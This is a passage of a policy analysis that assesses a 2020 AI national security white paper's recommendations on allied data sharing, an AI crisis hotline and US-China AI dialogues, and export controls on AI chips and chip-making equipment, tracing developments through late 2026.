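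Hurd gave another reason for sharing data in August, when he argued that China would always have more of it because its government does not care about civil liberties. The United States therefore needed either its allies' data or algorithms that could manage with less, he said. This argument is only partly convincing. Footage from Chinese street cameras does not help anyone recognise a submarine, and the white paper itself considers whether data is labelled and accessible as well as how much there is. The restriction to non-sensitive data also limits what the proposed centres could achieve, because the recordings most useful for military AI are often secret.

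Cooperation with allies grew. In September 2020 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center brought 13 countries together in an AI Partnership for Defense, probably too soon after the paper's release for the paper to have had much influence. NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021. In April 2023 Britain, Australia and the United States flew a mixed swarm of drones that detected and tracked military targets, and the three countries exchanged AI models while the drones were in flight. That trial is close to what recommendation 12 describes.

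The House kept the broad policy in its resolution, which favours alliances that promote democratic principles, joint research, common standards and interoperability, and a leading role in international forums. The section on national security omits pooled cloud computing and the data centres.

### A hotline for accidents involving AI

The white paper proposes talking with China and Russia rather than sharing with them. Recommendation 16 is to promote dialogues on AI safety in which the two sides also explain their military doctrines. Some would be "track 2" meetings, which involve only outside experts, and others would be "track 1.5" meetings, which officials also attend. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had already begun a track 2 dialogue on AI and security in 2019. Recommendation 17 is for the State Department and allies to explore procedures for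 communicating in a crisis and confidence-building measures, which are steps that help rivals avoid accidents and misreadings.

Wired compared the idea to the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed in 1963. Hurd argued for it by asking, "What does a Cuban missile crisis look like with the use of AI?" In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev had 13 days to exchange letters. If two automated defences start firing at each other, the fighting could be over before the two governments can talk. A hotline would then mainly help prevent further fighting, by letting one government tell the other that it had not ordered the first attack.

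The other government would have reason to doubt a claim of malfunction, because a state that had attacked on purpose might say the same. Recommendation 16 could help, because the claim would be easier to check if experts had already explained when that type of drone may fire without orders.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, supported the limits on chip exports but doubted that an AI hotline or special AI diplomacy would be worthwhile. He told Wired that events during the Cold War and since, most recently in cybersecurity, suggested that China and Russia do not take such programmes seriously.

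Recent events partly support him. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. But Washington and Moscow used their hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to avoid misreading each other's naval movements. The comparison with cybersecurity is also weaker than it looks, because agreements on hacking require a state to give up something it finds useful, whereas a hotline only requires it to answer. Still, China does not always answer, as its refusal in 2023 shows.

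On this point the House went slightly further than the white paper. The two institutes wanted the State Department to "explore" the potential for crisis procedures, while the House wanted the United States to build confidence by "establishing" them. The House also named shared concerns about AI safety as a subject for talks with both countries, but it did not mention unofficial dialogues.

### Talks with China from 2024 to 2026

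American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued separate accounts, in which the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. No second round followed before Biden left office. In November 2024, though, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. It was narrow, and neither government was known to be planning otherwise, so they gave up little by making it.

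The step closest to recommendation 17 came at the Washington summit of September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing the same dialogue and channel.

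The governments did not settle on a name. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, gave the American title as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese list still uses "AI". The difference is trivial, but the announcements also do not define "incident", which could cover a drone that fires by mistake, a commercial model that breaks into foreign computers, or both. Because the military memorandum is separate, it is unclear which channel an officer should use after an accident with an autonomous weapon.

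*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called China's one-page statement "light on details". It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to use working-level contacts to make stability between the two countries more durable. That is plausible, because such contacts can outlast good relations between two leaders. But China's earlier suspensions show that officials cannot keep a channel open when their leaders want it closed.

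Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader and vaguer.

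Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or that a general once approved the software. Verification would be hard even with a precise text. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a person approved a strike, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update.

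Lewis was too pessimistic if he meant that China would not take part, since it has now agreed to a dialogue and a channel. His deeper doubt, that China would not treat them as binding in an emergency, remains untested because there is no public record of either government using the AI channel in one. A joint drill, in which each side reports an invented accident and the other has to respond within an hour, would be better evidence than another summit statement. The United States has announced no comparable AI channel with Russia, the other country named in recommendations 16 and 17.

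## Chips: export controls on AI hardware and chip-making equipment

The last two recommendations concern the chips that AI runs on. Recommendation 24 is that the State and Commerce Departments should persuade allies, "especially Taiwan and South Korea", to match existing American controls on sales of advanced AI chips to the Chinese and Russian armed forces. Recommendation 25 is that the same departments should agree with Japan and the Netherlands on much stricter export controls on chip-making machines.

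Congress updated the law in this area in 2018. The Export Control Reform Act told the Commerce Department to develop controls for emerging and foundational technologies. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act strengthened the committee through which the government reviews and can block foreign investments in American companies. The Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET considered both laws significant progress but saw a gap concerning cutting-edge chips and chip-making equipment.

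### A narrow control and a broad one

CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* distinguishes list-based controls, under which a seller needs a licence to ship a listed item to anyone in China, from end-use and end-user controls, which cover only forbidden purposes and customers. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) gives a ban on selling chips to the Chinese military as an example of an end-user control, and a ban on selling them to any Chinese organisation that puts them in weapons as an example of an end-use control. Recommendation 24 covers only such military cases, so under it a Chinese internet company could still have bought the best American chips for its search engine.

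Recommendation 25 would have applied to every Chinese factory, civilian or military, that made chips below a certain size. Under its presumptive denial rule, officials would refuse an export licence unless the applicant showed a reason to grant it. The two institutes wanted China to keep buying most of its advanced chips abroad but to be unable to make its own. Press accounts of a plan to cut off China's access to AI chips obscure the difference between buying chips and making them.

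Flynn (2020) explains the reasoning in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. If the United States withholds chips but still sells chip-making equipment, China has a motive and the means to make substitutes. Flynn's example is the TaihuLight supercomputer, which Chinese engineers built with locally designed processors after American controls had kept Intel from supplying its own. It was the fastest supercomputer in the world for two years. Khan and Flynn therefore thought that export controls on chips might be inadvisable until equipment controls had reduced China's own capacity to make chips.

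### From AI systems to the machines behind them

A chip calculates with transistors, which are tiny switches. Smaller transistors are faster and use less power, and more of them fit on a chip. Engineers label each generation of chips by a feature size in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. A fingernail grows about five nanometres in five seconds, according to Khan and Flynn. For recent generations, the number is more a product name than a measurement of any part of the chip, but a lower number still means a more advanced process.

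The argument for the controls is that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, the main suppliers of chip-making equipment, could hold China back if they acted together. Advanced AI needs state-of-the-art chips, and only firms in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan could make them or were close to doing so. Khan and Flynn counted 94 chipmakers able to produce at 180 nm or below, a size introduced in 1999, but only three with current or planned capacity at 5 nm: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel. China was spending heavily to catch up, but it depended on foreign equipment. Flynn put the American share of the equipment market at 47 per cent, the Japanese at 30 and the Dutch at 17, while Khan and Flynn estimated that China made about 2 per cent of the world's supply.

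The most important chip-making machines are for lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost over $100 million each and were needed for 5 nm chips. ASML and Nikon of Japan made the older immersion machines, which can produce chips from 45 nm down to 7 nm.

Lithography machines for making chips at 45 nm and below were already on the control lists of the United States and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Russia, that agree on lists of weapons and civilian goods with military uses. Each member decides whether to grant a licence. Governments had approved most applications to export the machines to China, and Chinese factories had reached 14 nm. Presumptive denial was meant to end these approvals. The idea came from *Maintaining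 the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019), which noted that the US government already applied presumptive denial to many applications to supply Huawei.

### What the cost figures measure

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* puts the gap in speed and efficiency between the best specialised AI chips and old general-purpose ones at more than 10,000 times. CSET obtained a similar number in its 2020 brief *Why AI Chips Matter* by multiplying two advantages. State-of-the-art manufacturing made chips at least 10 times more cost-effective than chips made with old technology, and designing them for AI made them a further 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective for training. The product is 100 to 10,000, so the white paper's figure comes from the top of the range.

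That comparison exaggerates what equipment controls could do. Chinese engineers can design specialised AI chips, and controls on machines affect only how well a factory can make them. The white paper's other figure, that using 65 nm chips would cost 25 times as much as using 5 nm ones, is more relevant. It most likely comes from the CSET cost model behind Khan and Flynn's chart of the cost of making a chip with a fixed number of transistors and running it for three years. According to CSET's longer technical report, *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, old AI chips use so much power that overall costs rise at least tenfold.

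If training a system on 5 nm chips cost $20 million, within the "tens of millions" that the white paper gives for the most advanced systems of 2020, training it on 65 nm chips would cost 25 times as much, or $500 million. Few organisations would have paid that in 2020. Leading AI companies now spend more than that on computing, so the sum alone would not stop a determined government. The 25-fold increase would still be a burden, because training that costs $500 million on 5 nm chips would cost $12.5 billion on 65 nm chips.

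This assumes that China would be stuck at 65 nm, but it had already reached 14 nm, where the penalty is much smaller. If the penalty were threefold, the $20 million bill would rise only to $60 million. Refusing licences for new machines also leaves the old ones in place. Khan and Flynn assumed that foreign companies would stop servicing machines in China as well, and that Chinese firms could not maintain them alone over the long term. The chipmaker Fujian Jinhua had set a precedent when it halted work at a $6 billion factory after American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff in 2018. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of world capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The white paper gives the 65 nm result without the assumption about servicing, which recommendation 25 does not mention either.

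The white paper also omits a gap that Khan and Flynn had found in the control lists, which covered all EUV machines but not the more advanced immersion machines. Refusing licences for listed machines would therefore have left those immersion machines on sale.

### What the House kept and what Washington imposed

The U.S. House of Representatives mentioned chips and chip-making equipment only in the findings of its December 2020 resolution, where it called export and investment controls "important policy tools" for keeping such technology from China, Russia and other adversaries. In the clause headed "Export and investment controls," the House asked only that the United States work with allies to prevent the misuse of AI systems. The clause contains no size threshold, licensing policy or list of countries to negotiate with, so the resolution includes neither recommendation in usable form.

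The executive branch did much more. In December 2020 the Trump administration put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on a list of restricted companies and said it would presumptively deny licenses to export equipment to SMIC that was needed only for chips of 10 nm and below. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed China-wide controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules on equipment resembled recommendation 25, but those on chips went well beyond recommendation 24 because they covered civilian buyers.

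There was good evidence that chips would get past a purely military control. Almost all the AI chips that the Chinese army acquired between March and December 2020 came from American companies such as Nvidia and Intel, according to CSET's analysis of procurement records, reported in The Wire China's *Semiconductor Shakeup* (2022). The army often bought through intermediaries, and a seller who deals only with a civilian distributor cannot easily tell where a chip will end up. Getting Taiwan and South Korea to adopt the same rule would not have solved that problem.

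The broader rule also let capable chips through, but for a different reason. It defined banned chips by their performance, so Nvidia designed slightly slower ones for China. The Commerce Department judged that these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, or CSIS (2025). The department closed much of this loophole in October 2023 and issued further major updates in December 2024 and January 2025. The December update also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. The white paper does not mention this memory, which Epoch AI describes as perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production by late 2025. Most of it is made by Samsung and SK Hynix, which are South Korean, and Micron, which is American, so it gave the two countries another point of control.

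Allied agreement on equipment took longer. Before the white paper appeared, the Dutch government had declined, under American pressure, to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. Japan and the Netherlands followed the American controls of 2022 with wider ones of their own in May and June 2023, as IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* records. Recommendation 25 had called for this coordination nearly three years earlier, and Chinese factories had used the time to buy machines.

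### Lost sales

The white paper says presumptive denial "would not necessarily reduce revenue" for equipment makers, because chip production would move to other countries, where factories would buy the machines and sell the finished chips to China. In 2019, Khan had expected at least a short-term loss. Applied Materials, the largest American supplier, earned 30 per cent of its revenue in China, and ASML earned 15 per cent. Khan also warned that suppliers might move operations to countries without controls and that China might retaliate. China did so in 2023 by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

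The white paper's claim about revenue depends on the narrow scope of recommendation 24. If Chinese companies are barred from buying advanced chips from Taiwan, their purchases no longer fund machines there. A boom in demand from American AI companies has probably made up for much of this loss, but the two institutes did not predict it, so it doesn't show that their reasoning was right.

Export controls have directly reduced chip designers' sales. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion charge after the government restricted the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank, objected to the restriction, arguing that American firms need foreign revenue to pay for their next generation of products.

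This objection is fair when factories have spare capacity, but much weaker when they do not. CNAS (2026) argued in May that chip production was becoming the main constraint on building AI data centres. In that case, every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies. This applies even to older chips such as Nvidia's H200, which use the same limited manufacturing capacity as newer ones.

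Scarcity also complicates Eric Schmidt's view that outrunning rivals is better than blocking them. He was right that export controls do not produce inventions, and an American lead in research would be useful even if every control failed. But when chips are scarce, keeping them for American laboratories also speeds up their research. The head of China's DeepSeek said, in a remark quoted by the Institute for Progress (IFP), that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. Three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, so Chinese companies evidently did not consider domestic chips adequate substitutes.

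### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and then allowed limited exports that summer. In August Trump said he might also permit a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, with 30 to 50 per cent less performance. IFP calculated that such a chip would have roughly 12 to 17 times the computing power of an H20. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, apparently to push companies towards domestic chips.

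In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the online guide *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars*. In 2020 the two institutes blamed the same policy, as applied to chip-making machines, for letting China reach 14 nm. The effect depends on how many licences officials grant. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that 3 million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. IFP estimated that if H200 exports were unrestricted, the United States would have between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's computing power. Such forecasts are very uncertain, as this range runs from near parity to a commanding lead.

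### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smugglers can evade controls on chips more easily than controls on chip-making equipment. An AI chip fits in a suitcase and is useful to anyone with a server, while a lithography machine is enormous, needs specialist engineers and comes from a factory that makes a few dozen a year. Flynn had cited this difference as a reason to focus on equipment.

Renting is simpler still, because the chips never enter China. A Chinese company could pay a data centre in Malaysia to train a model on Nvidia chips and receive the results over the internet. The white paper does not discuss this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed such renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

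Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a seller to have a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that work as one unit are counted together. Those already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

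The threshold exempts small users. Renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies would be a poor way to train a leading model, because the chips must exchange data constantly. The word "knows" is the weak point, because it makes this an end-use control, like those the white paper favoured for chips. A customer who hides behind a shell company in Singapore may defeat it, just as the Chinese army's suppliers defeated such controls in 2020.

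### The bills before Congress

Congress may now go further than either recommendation. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains. The measures are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

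On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three measures. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200 is one generation older, and the government still allows its sale case by case. To counter smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require ways of checking where exported chips are. The MATCH Act, which would press allies to align their equipment controls with American ones, is the closest of the three to recommendation 25. None had become law by 5 December.

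### Chinese chips and models against the forecasts

The white paper's prediction that China would be confined to 65 nm chips was wrong, or at least governments never created the conditions for it. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. CSIS called the chip a legitimate breakthrough, since both the Trump and Biden controls had been meant to prevent it. SMIC made it with immersion machines, which the control lists only partly covered. Khan and Flynn's forecast about EUV was better. They expected the Dutch ban to keep Chinese factories from getting past 7 nm for the foreseeable future, and by late 2025 China still had no EUV machine in commercial production, though it was testing a prototype.

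Critics argue that the controls are pushing China to do without foreign suppliers. ITIF pointed out that TSMC made Huawei's main AI chip in 2019 and that Huawei has since had to turn to Chinese factories. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) summarises the sceptics' view that controls are worthwhile only if AI makes major advances soon. If those advances take 10 years or more, the sceptics argue, China will have its own chip industry and American firms will have lost revenue for nothing. Some of these sceptics still support stricter controls on chip-making equipment, which is close to Flynn's position in 2020.

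The controls probably sped up efforts that China had already begun. Before the white paper appeared, China had planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years, and its regulators rejected the H20 when it was on offer. Total output also matters more than a single successful chip. CFR put Huawei's production at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total AI computing power in 2025, and expected it to fall to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei could make more chips every year and still fall behind, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

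Chinese AI models have done far better than Chinese chips, and the best are only months behind the best American models. The white paper's premise that producing advanced systems without state-of-the-art chips is "infeasible" could still be right, because Chinese laboratories have trained models on American chips that they bought legally, obtained through smugglers or rented abroad. The rule on rented computing is therefore a better test of that premise than any earlier measure, provided that officials enforce it and do not offset it with large sales of the H200. CSET expected in 2020 that concerted allied limits could keep China from making state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade, but the allies' main controls on equipment are only about three years old.
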